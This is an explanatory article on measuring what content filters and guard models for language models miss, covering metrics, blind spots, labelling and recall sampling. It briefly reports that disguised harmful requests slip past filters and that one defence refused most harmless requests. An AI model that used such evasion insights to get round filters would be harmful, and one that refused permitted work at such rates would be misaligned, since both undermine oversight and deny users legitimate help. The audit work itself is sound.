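# Finding and measuring what text-based content filters for language models miss

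## How text filters work and what counts as a blind spot

A text filter automatically decides whether to allow, flag or block a piece of writing. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use filters to clean training text, screen what people type and check what the models write. Each filter is meant to enforce a policy, a set of written rules about what content to catch, such as threats, harassment or help with fraud.

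A filter can let through a text that breaks the policy (a miss, or false negative) or flag a text that the policy allows (a false alarm, or false positive). Misses tend to cluster in certain kinds of text. For example, a filter may catch nearly every open insult but miss most sarcastic ones, and its operator may never notice because people usually don't review unflagged texts. A blind spot is a describable class of wording in which the filter misses policy-breaking text much more often than it misses comparable policy-breaking text outside the class.

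### Word lists, classifiers and guard models

The simplest filter is a list of words or patterns that flags any text containing one of them. Suppose a forum bans insults and puts "nitwit" on its list. The list catches "you nitwit", but it also flags "my teacher told us never to say nitwit" and misses "I have met houseplants with more going on upstairs". Lists work better on things with a fixed format. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), a map of open safety tools, includes Octopii, a program that uses pattern lists among other methods to find identity documents and email addresses in files. An advantage of lists is that anyone can read one and predict what it will do.

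To build a trained classifier, developers gather texts, have people label them harmful or harmless, and adjust a statistical model until its output fits the labels. The classifier then gives each new text a score, commonly between 0 and 1, and flags the text if the score reaches a threshold. The best-known example is Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 to score comments for "toxicity". According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close on 31 December 2026. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service. They found that researchers often turned its scores into verdicts at an ad hoc threshold such as 0.7, and often did not report which threshold they had used. A score of 0.7 also does not mean that seven in ten such comments are toxic, because Jigsaw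 normalised the scores against a collection that was half toxic and half not, unlike any real comment section.

The operator chooses the threshold. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), Astroware AI's technical report on its filter of the same name, points out that the operator of a consumer chatbot and a company in a regulated sector may apply different thresholds to the same scores.

A guard model is a language model used as a filter. With Meta's Llama Guard or Google's ShieldGemma, the operator supplies the policy as part of the prompt, and can change the policy by editing that text. OpenAI's moderation service, by contrast, sorts text under a fixed list of thirteen categories. Hartmann and colleagues see a drawback in the flexible approach because whoever writes the prompt now defines the harm, and people track prompt versions no better than they tracked model versions. A general-purpose model can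 also act as a guard with no special training. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) compared 33 filters from 17 developers. They evaluated dedicated guards alongside general-purpose models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which they prompted to judge harm.

Guard models often output a word rather than a numerical score, but they can still have something like a threshold. Qwen3Guard, from the Qwen team, labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe. Its strict mode treats controversial text as harmful, so turning it on flags more text, just as lowering a classifier's numerical threshold would.

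Classifiers and guard models overlap. HaloGuard 1.0 is a language model, but it learns its policy from training examples. Its developers wrote a "constitution" of permitted and forbidden content, divided it into 2,940 subcategories, and generated about 1.26 million prompts from it.

### From words to scores

Classifiers and guard models first split a text into tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. A common word is usually one token, but an unusual name may be split into several. The model then encodes each token as a list of numbers, called its representation, and updates that list at each layer using the surrounding tokens. The representation of "haircut" therefore ends up different in a sentence about a barber than in one about bonds, at least if the model was trained on enough examples of both uses.

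To compute a score, GLiGuard, a small open filter (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026), puts the names of the possible verdicts and harm categories into the same sequence as the text, each behind a marker token. The model processes the whole sequence together, so the representation at each marker reflects both the label and the text. A small network turns each representation into a single number, which a formula then converts to a score between 0 and 1. For harm categories, the filter reports every label that scores at least 0.5. The filter can therefore err because the representation fails to capture what the text means or because the threshold is in the wrong place.

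### Where filters sit

Some filters screen text before developers train a model on it. Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that used Perspective to remove toxic text from data for training or tuning language models. Any toxic text the filter misses stays in the training set. The filter can also remove harmless text by mistake, and it may do so more often for some kinds of text than others. Perspective over-flags African-American English, so data it has filtered contains less of that dialect than it should.

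An input filter checks the user's request before it reaches the model. HaloGuard 1.0 filters only input. If an input filter misses a harmful request, the model may still refuse, or an output filter may catch the reply. The output filter is usually the last check before a person reads the text, but a harmful reply can look innocent without the question.

Anthropic built its newer filter for the Claude models around that difficulty. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage design. A lightweight probe, which computes little more than a weighted sum of numbers from Claude's internal representations, screens every exchange. Exchanges it flags go to a stronger classifier that reads the request and the reply together. Users never notice the probe's false alarms if the stronger classifier clears them, so Anthropic can set the probe to flag generously. Exchanges the probe passes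 skip the second check, so the stronger classifier cannot catch what the probe misses.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that over one month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. This false-alarm rate does not measure misses, which go unnoticed in ordinary traffic unless someone looks for them. Anthropic looked through more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to defeat a system, and found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. That is good evidence about determined attackers, but the share of everyday policy-breaking text that the system misses has to be measured separately.

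### Counting misses and false alarms

In *Beyond Accuracy*, for example, Dhara and Sheth (2026) trained RoBERTa-base, a standard pretrained language model, as a toxicity classifier on 20,000 items from Civil Comments, a public collection of reader comments from about 50 news sites. They tested it on 4,000 other comments. Under their policy, a comment counted as toxic if its toxicity score in the dataset was 0.5 or more.

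| | Filter passed it | Filter flagged it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Not toxic** | 3,566 correct passes | 118 false alarms | 3,684 |
| **Toxic** | 120 misses | 196 correct flags | 316 |
| **Total** | 3,686 | 314 | 4,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that were right, which here is (3,566 + 196) / 4,000, or 94%. That is only two points higher than the 92% a filter would get by passing every comment, because only 316 of the 4,000 comments were toxic.

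Recall is the share of policy-breaking texts that the filter caught, here 196 / 316, or 62%. The miss rate is the remainder, 120 / 316, or 38%. Precision is the share of flags that were correct, 196 / 314, also 62%. The false-alarm rate is the share of allowed texts that the filter flagged, 118 / 3,684, or 3.2%. Many papers report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.62 for this filter. F1 is useful for ranking systems, but readers cannot tell from F1 alone whether a poor score came from misses or false alarms.

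The filter got about one in thirty harmless comments wrong and more than one in three toxic ones (the second row of the table), which suggests that it leans towards under-detection. Dhara and Sheth conclude that it leans neither towards over-flagging nor towards under-detection, because the table has nearly as many false alarms as misses.

Precision also depends on how common toxic text is. Suppose the same filter, with the same error rates, ran on 10,000 comments of which only 100 were toxic. It would catch about 62 of the toxic comments and wrongly flag about 317 of the other 9,900, so precision would drop to roughly 16%. Recall would stay at 62%, although it can change between collections if they contain different kinds of toxic text.

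An overall miss rate is not enough because it does not show what kinds of comments a filter misses. Dhara and Sheth read selected cases and found that the missed comments were toxic in indirect or rhetorical ways, or only in context. The false alarms were mostly political or emotional comments with strong vocabulary but no harassment. Dhara and Sheth did not sort all 316 toxic comments into direct and indirect ones and calculate a miss rate for each, so their analysis gives good reason to suspect a blind spot for indirect hostility but does not establish how large it is.

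### Telling a blind spot from other failures

A filter that misses a tenth of the texts in every class will still look worse on some classes than on others in any small test, just by chance. Waibl and colleagues give a 95% interval with every rate on their leaderboard, and the intervals matter most for single categories, where the numbers are small. Their set of user requests has 100 texts per harm category. If a filter catches 70 of them, the sampling error is about 9 percentage points either way. A 5-point gap on such a test is therefore weak evidence of a real difference, while a 20-point gap is unlikely to be chance. Their categories are subjects, such as privacy or self-harm. A filter could do well on every subject and still do badly on a class of wording that cuts across them, such as sarcasm or trade jargon.

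A threshold that is too high can also look like a blind spot. For example, a filter with a threshold of 0.9 might miss 40% of plain insults and 45% of sarcastic ones. If lowering the threshold to 0.6 reduces both figures to about 10%, with some extra false alarms, then the filter was already scoring most sarcastic insults above 0.6 and the threshold was simply too high. The filter has a blind spot if sarcastic insults instead score around 0.05, the same as remarks about the weather, because any threshold low enough to catch them would also flag those harmless remarks.

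A case from Perspective comes close to this second situation. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2021 finding that the service scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. An operator using the common threshold of 0.7 would have had to lower it to 0.10 to catch the Hindi word. This is only one word, and real cases often fall between the two situations, with a class that scores a little low and a gap that narrows as the threshold comes down. It is therefore worth checking the miss rate at several thresholds before calling anything a blind spot.

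When a filter lets through harmful text that its policy doesn't cover, that is weak evidence of a blind spot. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested filters on harmful requests that use the technical vocabulary of finance, medicine and law. One of their examples asks how to obscure high "haircuts" in the valuation of assets. A haircut is a cut in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so the request is for help with misleading accounts. Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service scored below 1 out of 100 on F1 for such requests. Choi and colleagues treat this as a severe limitation, and it is one for a bank choosing a filter. But Jigsaw, which develops Perspective, defines toxicity in terms of rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments, and a polite question about asset valuation is none of these. The remedy is a different policy or a different product, and an auditor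 who records the near-zero score as a failure of detection will lead the developers to fix the wrong thing.

### Why blind spots arise

A common cause of blind spots is training data in which certain words appear mostly in harmful texts. Suppose 1,000 training texts contain the word "nitwit" and 950 of them are labelled "harmful". A classifier that reacts only to the word will be right on 95% of those texts, which leaves little error for training to correct and so little reason for the classifier to learn the meaning of the whole sentence. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) describes this mechanism in models trained to resist malicious instructions. Trigger words are frequent in the attack examples but few harmless examples contain them, so the model learns to react to the words. It then passes harmful text that lacks them and flags harmless text that contains them.

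This can happen even when the labels are correct. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) traced an early fault in Perspective to training comments that named a race, religion or gender. Most of these comments were labeled "toxic", and most of those labels were correct in context, but the model learned to associate the identity terms themselves with toxicity. HaloGuard's developers tried to break the association by pairing harmful prompts with harmless ones that share their topic and vocabulary. Borderline harmless prompts like these make up 48% of their data.

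Filters can also miss harm expressed in ordinary words. "Bless her, she tried" may be kind or contemptuous, and the words alone don't show which. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically misses implicit hate speech, which depends on background knowledge, and note that the service processes short texts in isolation, with no information about who is speaking to whom. More training examples can help a filter with indirect phrasing, but not when the deciding fact lies outside the text it receives.

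Filters handle new and unfamiliar vocabulary poorly because they have had few or no examples to learn from. Slurs and coded terms change, and a filter whose training stopped last year has no examples of this year's new ones. Specialist language causes a similar problem. When Choi and colleagues retrained their own filter without the financial, medical and legal examples, its F1 on specialist requests fell from 93.3 to 85.3. A drop is believable, but its size should be treated with some caution, partly because F1 combines misses with false alarms and partly because the training examples and the test came from the same production process, so some of the advantage may come from familiarity with its style. The "haircut" request also shows that a common word can cause this problem when it is used in an unusual sense, in this case a financial one.

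Languages with little training data combine several of these problems, since much of their harmful vocabulary is rare or absent in the filter's training data. François and colleagues found that existing content filters work mainly in English and cover only some harms. Carelessly adding examples in other languages can create a new problem: if most of the Hindi texts in a training set are harmful, the model may learn to treat Hindi itself as a sign of harm, and the false alarms would hide the misses. HaloGuard's developers therefore included both harmful and harmless examples in each of their 46 languages.

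## Setting up the audit: policy, system, labels and controls

To count a filter's misses, an auditor has to decide whether each text breaks the policy and whether the filter let it through. Both decisions can be hard. An auditor who settles the hard cases after seeing the results may unintentionally choose whichever answers make the results more interesting, so it is safer to set the rules for both decisions before testing.

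### A policy that two people would apply alike

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) asked three groups of 20 people to mark the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group went by personal feeling, one had a short definition of hate speech, and one had detailed guidelines. Average agreement was 94% with the detailed guidelines but only 73% with the short definition, no better than the 74% with personal feeling.

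A policy like "flag rude comments" will probably do no better. A more usable version might be: "Flag a comment that calls another person in the conversation stupid, ugly or worthless, directly or by clear implication. Do not flag self-deprecating jokes or insults that the writer quotes to complain about them." People will still disagree about "clear implication", so the policy also needs examples that fall just on each side of the line.

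Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, describe a way to find ambiguities in a policy. They needed very clear policies to train CoPE, a small guard model that applies whatever policy it receives. They had a language model reword each draft without changing its meaning, then had an automatic labeller apply both versions to the same texts. Where the labels differed, the wording was often ambiguous, so people read those texts and revised the policy. The team repeated this until the F1 between the two sets of labels was above 0.9. They also left out criteria that a reader can't judge from the text, such as whether a claim is true.

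Rules can also conflict. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) had several models apply the rules of the social network Bluesky to 4,000 posts. When one model called a post rude and another called it safe, the first tended to cite the definition of rudeness, while the second tended to cite the exceptions. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which covers its open guard model, recommends stating which rule takes precedence, avoiding words like "generally" and "usually", and sending ambiguous cases to a person.

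If the filter accepts a written policy, it should get the same text as the labellers. An audit that gives the filter only a summary will partly measure how the summary differs from the full policy. Majumdar and colleagues found that adding detailed rules to the prompt roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%.

### One text, three criteria

A clear policy can still mix several kinds of harm. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.2, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 7B judge the same texts under three separate criteria. The miss rates below are for 20,000 texts from Civil Comments, the collection of news-site comments that Dhara and Sheth also used.

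| Criterion | A text breaks it if | Flagging this would be a false alarm | Miss rates of the four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Appearance** | Sensitive language is explicit, repeated, severe or dominant | One mild swear word used for emphasis | 6–17% |
| **Intention** | The writer personally expresses, endorses or encourages harmful behaviour | A news report that quotes a threat | 38–75% |
| **Demonstration** | It contains practical instructions or detail that a reader could copy | A request for such instructions | 25–50% |

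The same models missed only 8–15% on the dataset's original labels, which combine several kinds of harm. An auditor who saw only that figure would not suspect that Gemini missed three quarters of the comments that broke the intention criterion. Under the appearance criterion, the models mostly made the opposite error, flagging comments for mild or incidental language.

The models also had trouble switching between criteria. When the intention and demonstration criteria required opposite verdicts on a chatbot conversation, the models got both right only 6–17% of the time. In one case, a user asked which piracy sites to avoid, and Llama flagged the question as if it contained instructions.

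The exact miss rates are less certain than the overall pattern. GPT-4.1 rated each text on six features, such as how far the writer endorses what the text describes, and fixed formulas turned the ratings into labels. When five people labelled 200 of the texts, their majority verdict matched these labels 82% of the time for appearance, 84% for intention and 98% for demonstration. Few comments broke the intention criterion, so a small share of wrong labels could explain many of the apparent misses. The demonstration figures for Civil Comments are probably based on a handful of texts, since every model's miss rate was exactly 25% or 50%.

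### Separating the filter from the model behind it

A chatbot can turn down a harmful request because a filter blocks it or because the language model refuses. The user may see a similar message either way. Counting both measures how safe the whole product is, but not how well the filter works.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, measured the filter's blocks and the language model's refusals separately. They put WildGuard, a guard model that reads only text, in front of two language models and sent 100 harmful requests in each test. When WildGuard blocks a request, it returns a fixed message and the language model never receives the request. They could therefore count the blocks by searching for that exact message, then count the model's own refusals among the remaining replies.

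In one test with 100 disguised requests, the WildGuard filter blocked 28 and the model refused another 34. An auditor who credited the filter with all 62 would report a miss rate of 38%, but the filter's own miss rate was 72%.

WildGuard's share of the refusals was 41–45% in all four tests of this kind. It was 0% when WildGuard received only a placeholder while the model got the actual request, and 99% when the evaluators gave WildGuard the undisguised request, which a filter in real use would not have. An auditor should therefore record exactly what text reaches the filter.

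Some commercial services make it easy to tell a filter's block from the model's own refusal. Anthropic marks a classifier's refusal with a special code, while a refusal by Claude itself arrives as ordinary text. Google's Gemini API returns an error code when a filter blocks something. However, according to Google's *Safety settings*, the adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. An auditor who keeps the defaults is mostly testing the model's own behaviour, plus a few protections that users cannot switch off, such as those for child safety.

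### Programming interface or website

The same model may also behave differently on a company's website and through its API, the interface that other programs use. One documented reason is the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. Anthropic's *System prompts* says that updates to the system prompt used on Claude's website and apps do not apply to the API. Microsoft warns that API settings and application design can affect what its filters do.

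In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent 100 sensitive statements to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 through both routes in October 2025. Human judges and two language models then decided which reply held back more.

| Judge | Gemini: website stricter | Gemini: API stricter | ChatGPT: website stricter | ChatGPT: API stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two people, judging together** | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
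| **GPT-4o** | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that the websites are consistently stricter. The human judgements only weakly support this, because chance could easily produce a split of 6 to 4 or 3 to 1. The researchers also collected only one reply per statement from each route, so some of the differences may be ordinary variation between replies from the same model.

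The two routes may not be equivalent, so an auditor should test the one that the people of interest use, and record the model version, filter settings, system prompt and dates. These records matter most in audits of commercial services, which can change without notice.

### What access the auditor needs

The available methods depend on how much of the filter the auditor can see.

| Access | What it allows |
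|---|---|
| **Verdicts only** | Estimating miss rates, testing rewordings, comparing filters and groups, using word frequency to choose tests |
| **Scores as well** | Trying several thresholds, searching for misses just below the threshold, measuring how much one word changes a score |
| **Internals as well** | Measuring representation shift inside the filter, tracing an error to part of the model |

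Microsoft's service is an example of the middle level. According to Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)*, the service can return a severity level for each harm category even when the operator has turned off blocking. It has only four severity levels, from safe to high, so an auditor can try a few thresholds but can't see small changes in severity.

Scores from different services may not measure the same thing. Microsoft's levels describe severity, whereas Google blocks text according to the probability that it is unsafe. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability than "The robot slashed me up", although the second is more severe.

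To measure representation shift inside a filter, an auditor needs the filter's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Eight of the 11 filters that Chakrabarti and colleagues compared have open weights, including Llama Guard 4, ShieldGemma and WildGuard. Without the weights, an auditor can measure the shift in another open model, but the shift in the filter under test may differ.

### Labelling the texts

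At least two people should label each text independently, without seeing the filter's output. Majumdar and colleagues used two labellers for every post and a third for disagreements. The two people in the website study discussed each case, which may produce good labels but doesn't measure how often they would have agreed on their own.

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of texts that get the same label from both people. It can be misleading when most texts are harmless. Suppose Ann and Ben label 100 comments:

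| | Ben: breaks the policy | Ben: allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: breaks the policy** | 5 | 5 |
| **Ann: allowed** | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 comments, which sounds good. But each of them marked 10% of the comments as breaking the policy. If they had done so at random, they would both have said "breaks" for 1% of comments (0.1 × 0.1) and both "allowed" for 81% (0.9 × 0.9), so they would have agreed 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

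kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If Ann and Ben had each marked half the comments as breaking the policy and still agreed on 90% of all comments, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80.

Percentage agreement can be just as misleading in real studies. In the website study, the human judges and GPT-4o agreed 80% of the time on whether two Gemini replies were similar, but kappa was only 0.30. Majumdar and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.81 on their posts. The hate-speech experiment used a version of kappa for larger groups, which was 0.78 with detailed guidelines and 0.15 with the short definition.

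Calculating agreement separately for each suspected blind spot is worthwhile because the overall kappa can hide disagreement on some of them. Two labellers might agree on nearly every open insult but hardly at all on sarcasm. Röttger and colleagues point out that even minimal guidelines can produce high agreement on clear-cut texts. They suggest treating disagreement as a sign that a labeller made a mistake or the guidelines are inadequate. If the guidelines are at fault, the auditor should revise them and relabel the affected texts, not just let a third person break the tie.

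Whether some texts break the policy will stay unclear. Zhang, Peng and Loftin let their labellers answer "uncertain". An auditor can do the same, then calculate the miss rate twice, first counting the uncertain texts as breaking the policy and then leaving them out. If a blind spot appears in only one calculation, the evidence for it is weak.

Language models can label far more texts than people can, but two models that agree with each other may share the same mistakes. When GPT-4o and Claude Haiku judged the similarity of Gemini's replies, their agreement (kappa) was 0.85 with each other but only 0.30 with the human judges. Shared mistakes are a particular concern when the filter is also a language model, because the labeller may mislabel the same texts that the filter misses. People should check a random sample of the automatic labels, including cases where the models agree.

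Labelling can also be distressing. Chakrabarti and colleagues list emotional overload as one limit on human reviewers, and their method reduces exposure because people read only the texts with conflicting labels. An auditor can also tell labellers in advance what they will see, limit their hours and let them skip texts without losing pay. Mild or invented examples are often enough to test whether a filter handles a kind of wording correctly.

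### Harmless texts for comparison

A filter can avoid all misses by blocking everything, including harmless requests. Zhang, Guan and colleagues found that, among defences for Google's Gemini models, the setup with the best safety score refused 74–100% of harmless requests.

Harmless texts are useful for measuring false alarms only if they are hard enough to classify. Majumdar and colleagues included 1,000 safe posts from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities, and none of the systems flagged any of them. On 1,000 random posts, however, only 31% of GPT-5.6's flags were correct, which implies about 35 false alarms.

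The best controls match the harmful texts in everything except the harm. To test a filter on sarcastic insults, an auditor might pair "Another triumph from the man who lost a race to a parked car" with "Another triumph for my umbrella, which opens only indoors". Both are sarcastic, but only the first insults a person, so a filter that flags both may be reacting to the sarcasm. The audit also needs plain harmless remarks, and plain insults to show whether sarcasm makes an insult harder to catch.

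Controls can change which filter looks better. Zhang, Guan and colleagues sent plainly written harmful requests to two guard models. WildGuard blocked all 100 and Llama Guard 3 blocked 81, so WildGuard looks better on misses alone. But WildGuard also blocked about 78% of harmless requests chosen to look suspicious, while Llama Guard 3 blocked about 10%. WildGuard blocked only about 13% of ordinary harmless requests. A false-alarm rate therefore means little without a description of the harmless texts used to measure it.

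### Separate texts for discovery and confirmation

An auditor who looks for blind spots in many places will find some that don't exist. Suppose a filter misses 10% of policy-breaking texts whatever words they contain. The auditor sorts the vocabulary into 200 groups, such as sports terms or old-fashioned insults, and for each group tests whether the filter misses texts containing its words more often than other texts. At the usual 5% significance level, each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, so on average 200 × 0.05 = 10 groups will look like blind spots by chance.

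Suppose eight of the groups are real blind spots and each test has an 80% chance of detecting one. The auditor will find about six of the eight, along with about ten false positives (192 × 0.05 = 9.6). Most of the findings will be wrong, and the auditor won't be able to tell from the results which ones.

The solution is to retest the 16 or so candidates on new texts. About five of the real blind spots will pass the second test, along with an average of 9.6 × 0.05 = 0.48 spurious ones. A stricter significance level in the first round, such as 0.05 / 200 = 0.00025, also keeps out spurious findings, but detecting the real ones then takes many more labelled texts.

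The new texts also give a less biased estimate of how large each blind spot is. A group becomes a candidate partly because its miss rate happened to be high in the first sample, so the estimate from that sample will usually be too high.

For this to work, the auditor has to set the confirmation texts aside at the start and not use them until the second test. Rewordings of one text, or several posts by one author, should go into the same set, because otherwise the second test partly repeats the first.

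Before opening the confirmation set, the auditor should also write down the exact definition of each candidate, the threshold and the comparison to make. Zhang, Guan and colleagues did something similar because they had planned their analysis of refusals only after collecting the data. They registered their predictions, then tested them on 20 new combinations of conditions, and the predictions held. In another experiment, they registered a guess about which step of a defence accounted for an effect, and the guess was wrong.

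## Estimating how much policy-breaking text gets through

The policy-breaking texts that a filter catches are fairly easy to count, because there are few enough flagged texts for people to check. The misses are scattered among the unflagged texts, which are usually far more numerous and almost all harmless.

Suppose a filter screens 1,000,000 texts in a month and flags 8,000 of them. People check all 8,000 and find that 6,000 break the policy. Precision is therefore 75%, but calculating recall requires looking through the other 992,000 texts.

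### A random sample of unflagged texts

The auditor draws 2,000 of the unflagged texts at random, has people label them, and finds that 4 of them (0.2%) break the policy. At that rate, the filter missed about 1,984 of the 992,000 unflagged texts. Recall is 6,000 / (6,000 + 1,984), or 75%, which matches precision only by coincidence, and the miss rate is 25%.

The recall estimate is uncertain because it rests on only four violations. If the sample had contained three, estimated recall would have been 80%, and with six it would have been 67%. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the violation rate is the rate at which a sample of 2,000 would have a 2.5% chance of containing four or more violations. The upper end is the rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of containing four or fewer. These rates are about 0.055% and 0.51%, which correspond to 540 and 5,070 misses. The 95% confidence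 interval for recall is therefore 54% to 92%.

The usual approximation, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, would give 60% to 99% here. It assumes that the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low by any given amount. That assumption is poor with only four violations, so an auditor should use the exact method when counts are this small.

More labels narrow the interval, but slowly. To estimate a share p to within a fraction d of its value, a random sample needs about this many texts:

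n = (1.96 / d)² × (1 − p) / p

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, used this formula to show how quickly the number of labels needed grows as violations become rarer. Estimating the share to within a fifth of its true value takes 865 labels if 10% of the texts break the policy, about 9,500 if 1% do, and about 96,000 if 0.1% do. The 0.2% in the example would need about 48,000 labels, which would narrow the range for recall to 72–79%. Wei and colleagues' annotator labelled about 600 comments an hour. At that rate, 48,000 would take 80 hours of work, or 160 if two people labelled each comment.

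Even if the sample contains no violations, the filter may still miss some. The auditor can be 95% confident only that the true rate, p, is below about 3/n, where n is the number of texts labelled. This "rule of three" works because the chance of finding no violations in n texts is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n. With 2,000 clean texts the limit is 0.15%, or 1,488 misses, so the auditor could claim only that recall is probably at least 80%. To support a claim of 95% recall, the auditor would have to label about 9,400 unflagged texts without finding a violation.

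*Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), shows that user reports can sometimes rule out part of the range without any sampling. Suppose users reported some of the unflagged texts and reviewers confirmed that 1,000 of them broke the policy. The filter then missed at least 1,000 texts, so its recall can't be above 6,000 / 7,000, or 86%. People who send reports aren't typical users, but the upper limit still holds because any unreported misses only lower recall. Since misses can go unreported, a low number of reports isn't evidence that the filter works. The limit is valid only if the reviewers apply the same policy to the same evidence and the 6,000 includes every correct removal of the kind in question.

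### Sampling by the filter's score

If the filter gives scores, the auditor can use them to sample more heavily where violations are more common. In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the unflagged texts into groups, samples each group separately, and scales each result up to the size of its group. Here the auditor again labels 2,000 texts, half from the 1% of unflagged texts with the highest scores and half from the rest.

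| | Highest-scoring 1% | Remaining 99% |
|---|---|---|
| **Unflagged texts** | 9,920 | 982,080 |
| **Texts labelled** | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **Violations found** | 100 | 1 |
| **Texts that each label stands for** | 9.92 | 982 |
| **Estimated misses** | 992 | 982 |
| **95% interval for misses** | 810–1,190 | 25–5,460 |

The two groups together give 1,974 misses and, again, 75% recall. Having 101 violations instead of 4 does not make the estimate far more precise, because the low-score group accounts for about 99% of the remaining variance. A single violation in that group represents 982 misses. Even if the figure for the high-score group were exactly right, recall could still be anywhere from 48% to 86%.

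The problem is the even split, because the most efficient split gives each group labels in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its labels, √(p(1 − p)). That is 9,920 × 0.30 = 2,976 for the high-score group and 982,080 × 0.032 ≈ 31,000 for the other, so only about 175 of the 2,000 labels should go to the high-score group. This split would match the precision of random sampling with about 40% fewer labels. An auditor can't know the right split in advance, but can estimate it roughly from a small first sample of each group.

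Sampling by score is also weak for finding blind spots. The filter nearly flagged the 100 violations in the high-score group. Lowering the threshold to cover the whole group would raise recall to about 88% but add about 8,900 false alarms, so these texts mostly show where the threshold is. The confident misses, violations that the filter scored like harmless text, are in the low-score group. By the estimate above, that group contains half of all the misses, but the auditor has found only one of them, which isn't enough to describe a class of wording.

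A second model's score may help more, because it can be high for a text that the filter scored near zero. But if both models learned from similar data, they may well miss the same kinds of text.

### Recall under the Digital Services Act

Estimating recall has become a legal matter in the European Union. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Wei and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't define accuracy. A platform could report the share of its filter's verdicts that are correct, a flattering 99.6% for the filter in the example.

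Wei and colleagues argue that the Act should be read as asking for precision and recall, partly because the EU's AI Act also uses the word "accuracy", and the expert guidelines that inspired it allow other measures where these suit the application better. They also connect each measure to a right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Precision reflects how often platforms wrongly remove posts, which interferes with freedom of expression, and recall reflects how often they leave up discriminatory posts, which affects the right to non-discrimination. Platforms also have a right to conduct business, so the law can't demand unlimited labelling, and the cost of estimating recall becomes part of the legal question.

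To see how far stratified sampling could reduce the number of labels needed, Wei and colleagues built a deliberately crude filter, a list of ten words, and ran it on about 1.7 million comments from Civil Comments. It caught only 33% of the toxic comments. About 4.1% of the comments it passed were toxic, and estimating that share to within a fifth of its value would have taken 2,247 labels with random sampling. They then trained a separate classifier to score the comments and divided the comments by score into eight groups of equal size. They used 50 labels in each group to see how evenly it was split between toxic and non-toxic comments, and gave more of the remaining labels to the more evenly split groups. This took about 940 labels for the same precision, or about 1,240 with a much simpler classifier that looked only at individual words.

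Although a bad classifier can waste labels, it doesn't bias this method's estimate, because people still decide what counts as toxic and each group is still weighted by its size. The evidence that the method saves labels is convincing for violations as common as these. For rarer violations, Wei and colleagues found that larger first samples worked better.

They then applied the method to personal attacks in six Reddit communities, using comments from December 2022 and 400 labels per community.

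| Community | Comments removed | Attacks among visible comments | Highest possible recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **r/politics** | 0.77% | 7.00% | 10% |
| **r/AskReddit** | 0.70% | 4.75% | 13% |
| **r/wow** | 0.75% | 4.25% | 15% |
| **r/pcmasterrace** | 0.89% | 4.00% | 18% |
| **r/sex** | 2.06% | 3.00% | 41% |
| **r/legaladvice** | 7.65% | 1.50% | 84% |

Wei and colleagues couldn't see why comments had disappeared, so they counted every removal as a correctly removed attack. Their recall figures are therefore upper limits. This matters most for r/legaladvice, where moderators also remove many comments for being off topic. If only one removal in ten there was for a personal attack, recall would be about 36% instead of 84%. The figures also include removals by people as well as software, while the DSA requires figures only for software.

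The published intervals are too narrow. Wei and colleagues give 9.2–10.7% for r/politics, based on 28 attacks among 400 comments. Treating those comments as a plain random sample gives roughly 7–14%, and stratification would narrow that only a little. Both intervals support the conclusion that r/politics removes few of its personal attacks.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (European Commission, 2024) made the reporting rules more specific by requiring platforms to report accuracy, precision and recall separately for each automated system, and to describe how they calculated them. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also break the figures down by language and report twice a year. Their first reports in this format covered July to December 2025.

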